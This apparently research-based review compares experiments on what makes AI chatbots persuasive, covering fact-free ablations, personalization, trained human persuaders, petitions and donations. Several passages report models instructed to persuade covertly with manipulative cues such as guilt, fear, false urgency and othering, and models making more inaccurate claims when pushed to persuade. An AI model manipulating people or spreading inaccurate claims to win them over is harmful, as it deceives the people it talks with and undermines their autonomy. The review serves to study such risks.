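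| Share of variation in maximizers explained (q) | Share of variation in compliance needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 14% | 14% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% |

A participant's trait would probably have only a modest influence on the persuader's choice of words, as in the first two rows, so it would need an implausibly large influence on compliance to explain away the result. Another property of the text could easily share half of its variation with maximizers, and would then need to explain only 2 per cent of the variation in compliance. For comparison, whether the persuader was Claude or a person explained about 3.6 per cent. The result is therefore fairly robust to hidden differences between quiz takers but fragile to hidden differences in the writing.

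Statistical significance is also a poor guide to robustness in large experiments. With 70,000 participants instead of 697, a t of 4 would make the right-hand side a hundred times smaller. A hidden cause explaining 1.5 per cent of the variation in both the tactic and the outcome could then account for the coefficient.

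## Removing or limiting a tactic by experiment

A sensitivity analysis shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be, but not whether one exists. With an ablation, researchers can rule out hidden traits of the participants, because they assign the restricted persuader at random. They then compare the two persuasive effects:

loss = effect of the unrestricted persuader − effect of the restricted persuader

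If the unrestricted persuader moves attitudes by 10 points and the restricted one by 4, the restriction reduces the effect by 6 points, or 60 per cent. Researchers need coded features only to check that the tactic disappeared.

Removing a tactic shows how much less attitudes change when the persuader fills the gap with something else, which is not the same as the tactic's share of the credit. Suppose facts and stories together move people by 10 points, either one alone moves them by 9, and a persuader with neither moves nobody. Removing either one reduces the effect by 1 point, although removing both reduces it by 10. If facts and stories work only in combination, removing either one reduces the effect by 10 points, so the two losses add up to twice the effect.

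Models also follow instructions to avoid a tactic imperfectly. If a model told to avoid facts still makes half as many factual claims as before, and every claim counts equally, a ban that would lower persuasion by 6 points when fully obeyed will lower it by 3. A ban can also make messages vaguer or less responsive, and the measured loss then includes the effect of those changes. Ablations therefore rely on the exclusion restriction, just as prompts that add a tactic do.

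### Election chatbots without facts

In Canada, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the participants to chatbots that had to argue for a candidate without facts. In Poland, they tested chatbots without facts, chatbots without personalization, and chatbots with no instructions on how to persuade. The chatbots without persuasion instructions did about as well as the standard ones. The effects below are differences between participants whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates.

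| Country and chatbot | Gap in preference (points) | Loss against the standard chatbot (95% interval) | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, standard | 10.0 | | |
| Canada, without facts | 4.2 | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) | 59% |
| Poland, standard | 9.9 | | |
| Poland, without facts | 2.2 | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) | 78% |
| Poland, without personalization | 8.4 | 1.6 (−2.9 to 6.0) | 16% |

The losses in persuasive effect without facts are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. Allowing for the margins of error in both groups, roughly 33 to 84 per cent of the effect was lost in Canada and 53 to 100 per cent in Poland.

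The chatbots for all four candidates were less persuasive when they avoided facts. Preference for Carney rose by 4.6 points over a conversation with his standard chatbot and by 2.0 with the one that avoided facts. The corresponding increases were 5.2 and 2.5 for Poilievre, 5.2 and 1.9 for Trzaskowski, and 5.2 and 0.4 for Nawrocki. Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent after talking with his fact-free chatbot. Some of that shift may have happened only because people who give extreme ratings at first tend to give milder ones later.

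Voting intentions give weaker support. In Canada, Poilievre's standard chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for him by 7.2 points, and his fact-free chatbot raised it by 2.5. Removing facts reduced the effect of Carney's chatbot by less, and that reduction was not statistically significant. In Poland, the estimated reductions for the first round of the election were 2.8 and 4.4 points, with margins of error of 5 to 6 points. Yes-or-no measures such as vote choice also miss small shifts.

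### What the ban on facts also removed

The standard prompt instructed the model to take a fact-based approach, make compelling arguments and respond thoughtfully to the participant's concerns. The fact-free prompt replaced these instructions with one to keep to generalities. It also banned rationality, counter-evidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any strategy based on reason, and described the model as part of a study of persuasion without factual argument. The 59 and 78 per cent losses therefore measure the combined effect of removing facts, reasoning and most rebuttals.

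A model banned from using facts may also argue badly. In one example from Canada, the chatbot compared the economy to a ship in turbulent waters with Carney as its seasoned captain, and then to a garden with Carney as its skilled gardener. A good speechwriter under the same rules might have told a moving story about one family. The experiments show that these models persuaded much less without facts, but they don't show how well a better storyteller would do.

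The ban also seems to have been incomplete. The accuracy analysis for Canada has 2,978 observations from the standard chatbots and 1,497 from the fact-free ones, although the two groups were almost the same size. If these observations are the checkable statements that the researchers rated, the ban removed only about half of them. The measured loss would then be smaller than the loss from a complete ban on facts. But the ban also covered reasoning, which would make the measured loss larger than the loss from removing facts alone. The data don't show which error is bigger.

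The Polish chatbot without personalization received no information about the participant and was instructed to give reasons that would suit anyone. It could briefly acknowledge each message but not adapt its tone or content. Its prompt also left out the request for analogies and metaphors, and the coders found less storytelling, empathy and rapport in its conversations. Its effect was still only 1.6 points smaller than the full chatbot's, and about 6.2 points larger than the fact-free chatbot's (roughly 2.3 to 10.0).

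A restriction that removes several tactics at once is easier to interpret when it reduces persuasion only slightly. Any part of the ban on facts and reasoning could be responsible for the 7.7-point loss in Poland. But if a chatbot loses only 1.6 points without personalization and much of its empathy and storytelling, none of these tactics was adding much, unless the generic messages compensated in some other way, such as by giving more space to facts. The interval includes a loss of 6 points, or 60 per cent of the effect, so personalization may have contributed something.

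Personalization might matter more for getting people to vote, but the evidence is inconsistent. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, his standard chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with his opponent's chatbot, and removing personalization erased this gain. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the estimated effect of removing it was a gain of 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Chatbots that personalized their messages but had no instructions on how to persuade showed the same reversal between the two groups.

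### Conspiracy beliefs without counter-evidence

Evidence can directly contradict a conspiracy theory, which is a claim about what happened, whereas a preference between candidates also depends on values and loyalties. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their belief. The model received the rating, the written reasons as the participant's opening message, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory was wrong. A control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic.

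These conversations lowered belief in the theories, but the design combined several possible causes. The AI offered facts, tailored them to the participant's reasons, tried openly or covertly to persuade, and wrote at length. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same researchers with 1,297 participants and GPT-4, varied the conversation across eight randomly assigned arms. Five of the variations are listed here.

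| Change to the conversation | Possible cause it tests | Did belief still fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned that the AI aimed to change their minds | Hidden intent to persuade | Yes |
| Participants were asked to debate the AI | A cooperative setting | Yes |
| The AI gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade | Rhetoric beyond the facts | Yes |
| The AI was concise | Length | Yes |
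| The AI tried to persuade without presenting counter-evidence | Counter-evidence | No |

The last arm resembles the fact-free arms in the election experiments, and it had a null effect. The arm with factual information alone removed most other persuasive effort, a test the election experiments lack. Together, the two arms suggest that counter-evidence was necessary for the persuasive effect and that facts were enough to produce it, at least for this model and these beliefs.

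The results for individual arms are less precise than the overall pattern. Eight equal arms would have about 160 participants each. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for a difference between two arms would be about 5 points. A concise AI could therefore be a few points less effective without the researchers detecting it.

The ban on counter-evidence also limited the AI's ability to respond to the reasons participants had just listed for believing the theory. A persuader that cannot rebut those reasons must change the subject or talk around them, which may seem evasive. Costello, Pennycook and Rand conclude that the dialogues work mainly through factual counter-arguments aimed at each person's reasons. The Polish result suggests that generic reasons can persuade nearly as well when the subject is an election candidate, but someone who believes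 a theory because of one photograph may need an answer about that photograph. Separating the effect of evidence from the effect of answering the participant's reasons would require an arm that presented good evidence against the theory while ignoring those reasons.

The coded transcripts are consistent with the ablation result. Reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of belief change, and participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. The mediation result alone could be confounded, for example by open-mindedness, since participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more. The ablation avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to the arm without counter-evidence.

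### Changing who appears to be speaking

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether facts from an AI persuade only because people regard a machine as impartial. The 955 participants each reported either a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief, and an AI argued against it with facts and evidence. The researchers randomized whether they described the AI as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it used a human-like conversational tone. Belief fell in all conditions, with no significant differences between them.

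*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how large a difference the label could make to written policy messages. The messages moved attitudes by 9.7 points on average. Those labelled as AI-written moved them 1.0 point less than those labelled as human-written, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. Most participants believed the labels (94.6 per cent for AI and 89.3 per cent for human), so disbelief can't explain the small difference.

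The source of a message can still affect persuasion when people have a reason to distrust that source, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates. In that experiment, ChatGPT tried to persuade people to accept economists' consensus view.

None of these experiments tests whether facts cause persuasion, because every version of the persuader kept its facts, but they make it unlikely that the facts worked only because an AI delivered them. The researchers who presented the AI as a human expert suggest in the published version that a real expert with the same facts would be equally effective, but they doubt that most people could draw on so much information.

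### AI against trained persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing this in their 2026 experiments, which compared AI with people selected, trained or paid to persuade. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in a live text chat, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to rely on information. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose each message on the spot.

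| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

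The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy proposals, and the best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below the AI's average.

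After coaching, the debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before coaching. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools the AI's results across experiments.) The debaters themselves improved by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. In the first two experiments, participants left some conditions more often than others, but the AI still led under worst-case assumptions about those who left.

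### Capping length and speed

In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' replies. This is closer to an ablation than coaching, which was meant to raise people to the AI's level.

The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day:

ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

The new target is ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the intended average reply length, p is the share of the planned sample already collected, and M is the model's average reply length so far. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of the sample, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. This matches the average length over the whole experiment, but individual replies may still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

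The table compares the result with the debaters, whose claim counts are estimates based on their reported gain from coaching.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before a reply | Claims per conversation | Effect against control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | About 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Capped AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | About 9.7 |
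| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | About 13.9 |

The cap reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers randomized the cap, this is good evidence that some consequence of writing longer and faster replies caused the AI's lead.

The researchers argue that this consequence is the number of claims. Under the cap, participants' ratings of their partner's arguments and their sense of having learned both fell by about 12 points, while enjoyment and the sense of being understood fell only about half as much. The researchers also cite the close fit between the number of claims and persuasive effect (an R² of 0.89) across the 13 conditions in the first two experiments.

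These ratings favour information over warmth, but the cap changed both. Participants who waited a minute and a half for two or three sentences enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, and either could have reduced the AI's effect. The cap led to fewer claims, fewer words, longer waits and a less pleasant conversation all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the 4.2 points.

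The correlation across conditions has similar limits. The conditions differ in much more than claims, including who or what wrote the messages. Among the human groups alone, the fit is also 0.89, but there are only four groups, and four unrelated points would fit a line that well about 6 per cent of the time.

### Why did the coached debaters tie with the capped AI?

The coached debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the capped AI and were equally persuasive. This is a problem for the idea that claims explain everything, which the cap itself can be used to check. Cutting claims from 37 to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. If persuasion depends only on the logarithm of the number of claims, then

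slope = 4.2 / ln(37/12) = 3.7 points per log unit

Each halving of the number of claims would therefore reduce the effect by about 2.6 points. Going from 12 claims to 4.6 should reduce it by another 3.6 points, so the capped AI should have beaten the coached debaters by that much. But the upper end of the interval around the actual difference is 1.6 points.

The tie between the capped AI and the coached debaters is still compatible with an R² of 0.89. A line through the elite debaters (3 claims, 8.3 points) and the unrestricted AI (37 claims, 13.9 points) predicts 11.4 points for the capped AI, which is 1.7 too high, and 9.3 for the coached debaters, which is 0.4 too low. When effects range from under 5 points to about 14, errors of this size barely reduce R². A high R² shows that the number of claims orders the conditions well, but it can still fail to predict the one comparison that matches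 persuaders on length and speed.

The tie is also consistent with the regression on single conversations, in which people were slightly more persuasive than AI at equal numbers of claims once the researchers included the capped AI. Each claim may therefore persuade more when a person makes it than when AI does.

Coding errors could explain part of the tie if the model coder misses claims in people's short messages. But it would have to miss about 60 per cent of the debaters' claims, and none of the AI's, for the debaters to match the capped AI on claims.

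Another possibility is that debaters choose claims better, or do something else well that the claim count does not measure. The human persuaders' own reports give little sign of what this might be. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the participant's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

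The cap may also have made the AI worse in ways unrelated to claims, as the lower ratings for enjoyment and understanding suggest. If the awkwardness of the capped conversations accounted for 2 of the 4.2 points, the remaining 2.2 would imply a slope of about 2.0 points per log unit, about half the slope implied by the full 4.2. The predicted lead over the coached debaters would then fall from 3.6 points to 1.9, close to the edge of the interval.

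Finally, length and speed could themselves persuade, with claims only accompanying them. This is the simplest explanation for the tie, since the capped AI and the debaters wrote replies of about the same length at about the same pace. It fits less well with claims being more strongly associated with persuasion than words were. The concise arm of *Just the facts* also counts against it, because shorter replies did not undermine the effect on conspiracy beliefs.

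Speed is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counter-arguments. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, because attitudes that people change without much thought tend to revert sooner. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, a median of 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's effect had not faded proportionally faster. This is weak evidence against the speed explanation, because little of either effect remained.

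An experiment could separate these explanations by holding reply length and delay constant and randomizing only the number of claims. One group might get 300-word replies with 5 claims and another 300-word replies with 40, all sent without delay. If both groups' attitudes changed by the same amount, the AI's lead over people would have to come from the length or speed of its replies.

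## Emotional appeals, storytelling and personalization compared with facts

Chatbots lose much of their persuasive effect when researchers stop them from using facts. But to show that facts matter more than psychological techniques, researchers also have to measure how much those techniques persuade people. Of these techniques, they have tested personalization most thoroughly.

### Personalization

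A model can tailor its arguments to each person at almost no cost, so many researchers feared that personalization would be AI's main persuasive advantage. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

- They added the participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on conversations accompanied by each participant's attitude, reasons and nine personal details, such as age, gender, ideology and party.
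- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among candidate replies.

Personalization, pooled over all three methods, added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it, an increase of about 5 per cent. No method added more than 1 point in any study. By comparison, instructing a model to supply facts added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic prompt.

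Personalization can help only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments. Suppose one argument moves half of the participants by 10 points and the rest by 8, and another argument does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves them by 9 points on average, and sending each person the better argument for them moves them by 10, a gain of 1 point. If the effects were 16 and 2 points, the average would still be 9 without matching, but 16 with it. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small gain as support for theories in which people respond to arguments in much the same way. However, the gain would also be small if the models matched arguments to people badly.

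Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported an apparently much larger gain. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants whose GPT-4 opponent had this information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person (95% interval 26.0 to 160.7).

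That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the personal data. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), covered 820 of the eventual 900 participants. In that sample, GPT-4 raised the odds over a human opponent by 81.7 per cent with the data and 21.3 per cent without, so the data alone raised them by about 50 per cent (1.817 / 1.213 = 1.50). The published article first described this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers later found a calculation error, and their *Author Correction* (2026) gives an increase of 48.7 per cent with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 (p = 0.07).

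A rough conversion puts this result on the same scale as the 0.43 points:

difference in standard deviations ≈ ln(odds ratio) / 1.81

The natural logarithm of 1.487 is 0.40, so the data raised agreement by about 0.22 standard deviations. If final ratings on a 0–100 scale vary by about 20 points among people with the same starting attitude, this equals 4.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 9.1. The two results are compatible because the gain of 0.43 points lies inside this interval. The debates involved too few people to distinguish a gain of half a point from a gain of nine points.

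The experiments also differed in ways that could make personalization more useful in the debates.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Salvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the persuader knew | Attitude and reasons, and with two methods nine personal details | Six demographic details |
| Format | Free chat of 2 to 10 turns | Timed opening, rebuttal and conclusion |
| Participant's task | Discuss an issue | Argue for a randomly assigned side |
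| Topics | 707 political issues | 30 propositions that people could debate without research |
| Effect of personal data | 0.43 points | 48.7 per cent higher odds |

Salvi and colleagues left out topics that people could not debate without looking up evidence, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. This gave facts less chance to persuade, so tailoring arguments to the person may have mattered more. The format could also matter, because a chatbot without personal data can still adapt to what the participant writes in a free chat, but has fewer chances to do so in three timed stages.

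A written message gives the persuader no chance to adapt. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, researchers had ChatGPT write messages matched to readers' psychological traits, such as personality and moral values, and found them effective in marketing, politics and health. Traits may also be a better basis for tailoring than demographics. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a characteristic should not persuade people who don't consider that characteristic important.

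### A personalized assistant that persuaded less

Tailoring can also backfire. In an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, decided whether to approve the budget, and then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

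The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, and the researchers randomized how it presented them. The contextualized version told participants it would use their background to explain things, then used analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding contextualization or warmth alone made it about 7 points less persuasive. Adding both made it 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference that was not statistically significant.

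Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to a participant's hobbies may seem out of place in an otherwise neutral reply, and that analogies may dilute the arguments. The contextualized replies were about 21 words longer but contained no more information about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of contextualization and warmth were no longer significant, but their interaction was. The study was also small, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting standardized effects of 0.20 or more. The estimated effects of the two cues were 0.15, and when a study detects effects smaller than it was designed to find, its estimates tend to be too large.

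The experiment shows more convincingly that an AI can persuade without personalization. In each version, between 54 and 60 per cent of the participants who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between versions. But the arguments were the same in every version, so the experiment tested only personalized presentation. A model that chose different arguments for a nurse and an engineer might do better. Lin and colleagues let their chatbots do this in Poland, where withholding personal data led to only a small and uncertain loss of persuasion.

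### Emotion, stories, moral values and listening

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the persuasion prompt in 2025 across eight strategies, several of which psychologists and political scientists had recommended as alternatives to facts. In moral reframing, the persuader appeals to values the listener already holds, for example by arguing for environmental protection on grounds of patriotism. Deep canvassing, developed for doorstep campaigns, relies on open questions, listening without judgement and exchanging personal experiences.

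| Prompt | Difference from the basic prompt, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Next-best strategy | +1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) |
| "Be as persuasive as you can" | 0 (reference, 8.34 points above control) |
| Moral reframing, deep canvassing | Significantly below the basic prompt |

Storytelling gained at most 1.37 points over the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy, possibly because they took up space the model would otherwise have filled with evidence. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

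Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that facts persuade more than these psychological strategies, "at least as implemented by current AI". The qualification matters because the result depends partly on how well the model carries out the instruction, as with Lin and colleagues' fact-free chatbots. Some techniques may also work better for human persuaders than for models. For example, a canvasser can describe her own brother's illness, but a model must invent a story or borrow one.

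Models may also interpret an instruction in ways its author does not expect. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to write either emotional or rational arguments on controversial topics such as abortion and the death penalty. The researchers then counted words from published lists associated with emotion and with reasoning.

As expected, the emotional prompt produced more emotional words, including words of anxiety and sadness, though words of anger were more common under the rational prompt. The emotional prompt also produced more words associated with reasoning, such as those expressing insight or certainty, on nearly every measure. Four judges looked for six classic techniques of influence in 517 of the texts. Overall, 59 per cent appealed to what other people do or think, 45.6 per cent appealed to authority, and only 8.3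 per cent used scarcity, the suggestion that an opportunity is limited.

The study did not measure how these texts affected readers' attitudes, and its word lists are a crude way to analyze what the models wrote. Even so, the results suggest that an "emotional" prompt can change a model's reasoning as well as its tone. If text from such a prompt persuades poorly, the change in reasoning may be the cause, rather than the emotion.

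GPT-4o's ratings of the 2025 conversations suggest that models use recognizably different strategies on request, but the ratings don't assess how well the models use them, such as whether a story is any good.

Results from human persuaders don't depend on a model's storytelling, and in the 2026 experiments people did no better with stories, values or listening than with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 6.0 points ahead of people in conversations that didn't rely mainly on facts (95% interval 4.4 to 7.6). That was about the same as its lead over the professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

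This weakens the objection that psychological techniques fail only because models use them badly. But the human persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves. Some might have turned to stories only after facts had failed, so storytelling would appear mainly in difficult conversations and look less effective than it is. The conversations were also in text, so persuaders could not use their voices or facial expressions. The researchers cite a large study in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive, so the text format may not be the whole explanation.

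### Do manipulative cues go with larger effects?

People worry most about persuasion that uses fear, guilt and social pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how often a model used such techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

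The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. One group chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative cues. Another group chatted with the same model, which was instructed to pursue the goal without inventing misinformation and was not told about the cues. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

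In the public policy chats, a model coder checked each reply for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning (casting a group as outsiders or attacking it)
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The coder found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the prompt called for cues, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. Both versions of Gemini changed beliefs and increased willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did. The researchers detected no significant difference between the two versions, even though the one told to use cues produced manipulative replies more than three times as often.

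A modest gain is still possible. If participants were spread evenly, each condition had about 1,100 people discussing public policy, and the researchers split them between two measures of belief based on their initial beliefs. With roughly 550 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in the share who changed their belief would be about 6 percentage points.

In the other two domains, the manipulative prompt did better than the prompt without cues on some measures, strengthening participants' existing beliefs about investments more often and reversing more beliefs about supplements. The researchers had validated their coder only on public policy conversations and did not count cues elsewhere, so they could not link these gains to the cues. A prompt that asks for manipulation may also make a model more insistent in ways that none of the eight labels captures.

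Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while othering and creating doubt were associated with more. These associations may not be causal, because Gemini chose when to use each cue and may have tried guilt on participants who were already resisting. The cues were also uncommon, so coding errors could have hidden real effects. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict whether it succeeds, and recommend measuring the two separately.

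### Signing a petition

Except for part of the DeepMind study, these comparisons all measure what people think rather than what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether British participants would sign a real petition after talking with a model that tried to persuade them to. The petitions covered subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and pig welfare. A signature counted only if the participant submitted their name and email address on a separate page. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, the researchers randomly assigned eight strategies.

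| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Increase in signing over control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any of the other seven as it saw fit | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the participant plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
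| Identity labelling | Describe the participant as someone who acts on her values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have her imagine how she would feel if she did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give evidence that the cause is important and urgent | 16.2 |

Issue information was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it. In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, prompts to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts. They raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the other prompts. This suggests only that issue information is no better than other strategies at getting people to sign, and the evidence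 that it is worse comes from the second experiment.

How much participants felt they had learned tracked a strategy's effect on support but not its effect on signing. In the second experiment, the average learning rating for each strategy had a correlation of 0.85 with the strategy's effect on support and −0.16 with its effect on signing. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlations were 0.87 and −0.15.

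The correlation of −0.16 between feeling informed and signing is imprecise because it is based on only eight strategies. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.61, so a moderate positive link is still possible. Chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the lack of a positive correlation. A test for differences in signing between strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected from chance alone, so about two thirds of the variation reflects real differences.

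The correlation of 0.85 may also be too high, because participants' learning ratings can reflect having just changed their minds. A signature is less prone to this problem. But the higher support under the issue-information prompts does not depend on the learning ratings, so facts probably have a real advantage in changing attitudes.

One explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Suppose 100 opponents and 100 supporters each talk with a chatbot. Facts might move every opponent's support from 20 to 35 out of 100. Average support would rise by 7.5 points, but no one else would sign, because someone at 35 is still opposed. Helping people plan might lead 30 more supporters to sign, which would raise the signing rate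 by 15 percentage points without changing anyone's opinion.

A campaign that used the attitude results to choose issue information over implementation intentions would therefore collect about 5 fewer signatures per 100 conversations. The choice of tactic also matters less for signing than for attitudes. Effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some tactics did not increase support significantly.

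The other experiments also show that effects on attitudes don't always carry over to behaviour. In Yazan and colleagues' study, contextualization and warmth changed confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on budget decisions. In the DeepMind study's public policy chats, Gemini increased willingness to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations.

### Raising money

A persuader can use facts to prompt action by describing what the action achieves. In the final 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity after the conversation. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations accomplish, rather than about child poverty in general.

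| Persuader | Participants | Increase over control in the share of the £1 bonus donated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3 points (16.6 to 26.0) |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6) |

The AI raised 14.7 points more than the canvassers (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), or nearly 15p more per participant. The share of participants who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more of their bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

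The result shows that an AI instructed to give facts can raise money, but it does not show that the facts were the cause. The AI also wrote longer replies than the canvassers and sent them faster. Participants rated it furthest above the canvassers for helping people plan how to give (15.0 points) and leading them towards a commitment (12.6), with a smaller gap for information about impact (10.3).

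To rank impact facts against other ways of raising money, researchers would need to give the same AI different prompts, as in the petition experiment. In that experiment, impact information ranked below the top three strategies.

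## Why factual claims persuade, and whether they need to be true

Information density counts fact-checkable claims whether or not they are true, so a persuader can score high by inventing statistics. If the invented statistics change minds, the conversation counts as evidence that facts persuade. To learn whether people respond to the truth, researchers have to rate claims for accuracy as well as count them.

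### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) counted a claim as accurate if GPT-4o, using web search, rated its accuracy above 50 out of 100. By this measure, 81 per cent of all claims were accurate. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' ratings.

The models were less accurate where they persuaded most. The information prompt asked for many high-quality facts, but only 62 per cent of the claims GPT-4o (March 2025 version) made under it were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

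The researchers also used a machine-learning model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization would persuade most, and examined the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved attitudes by 15.9 points on average. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Participants in these conversations therefore received roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in the average conversation.

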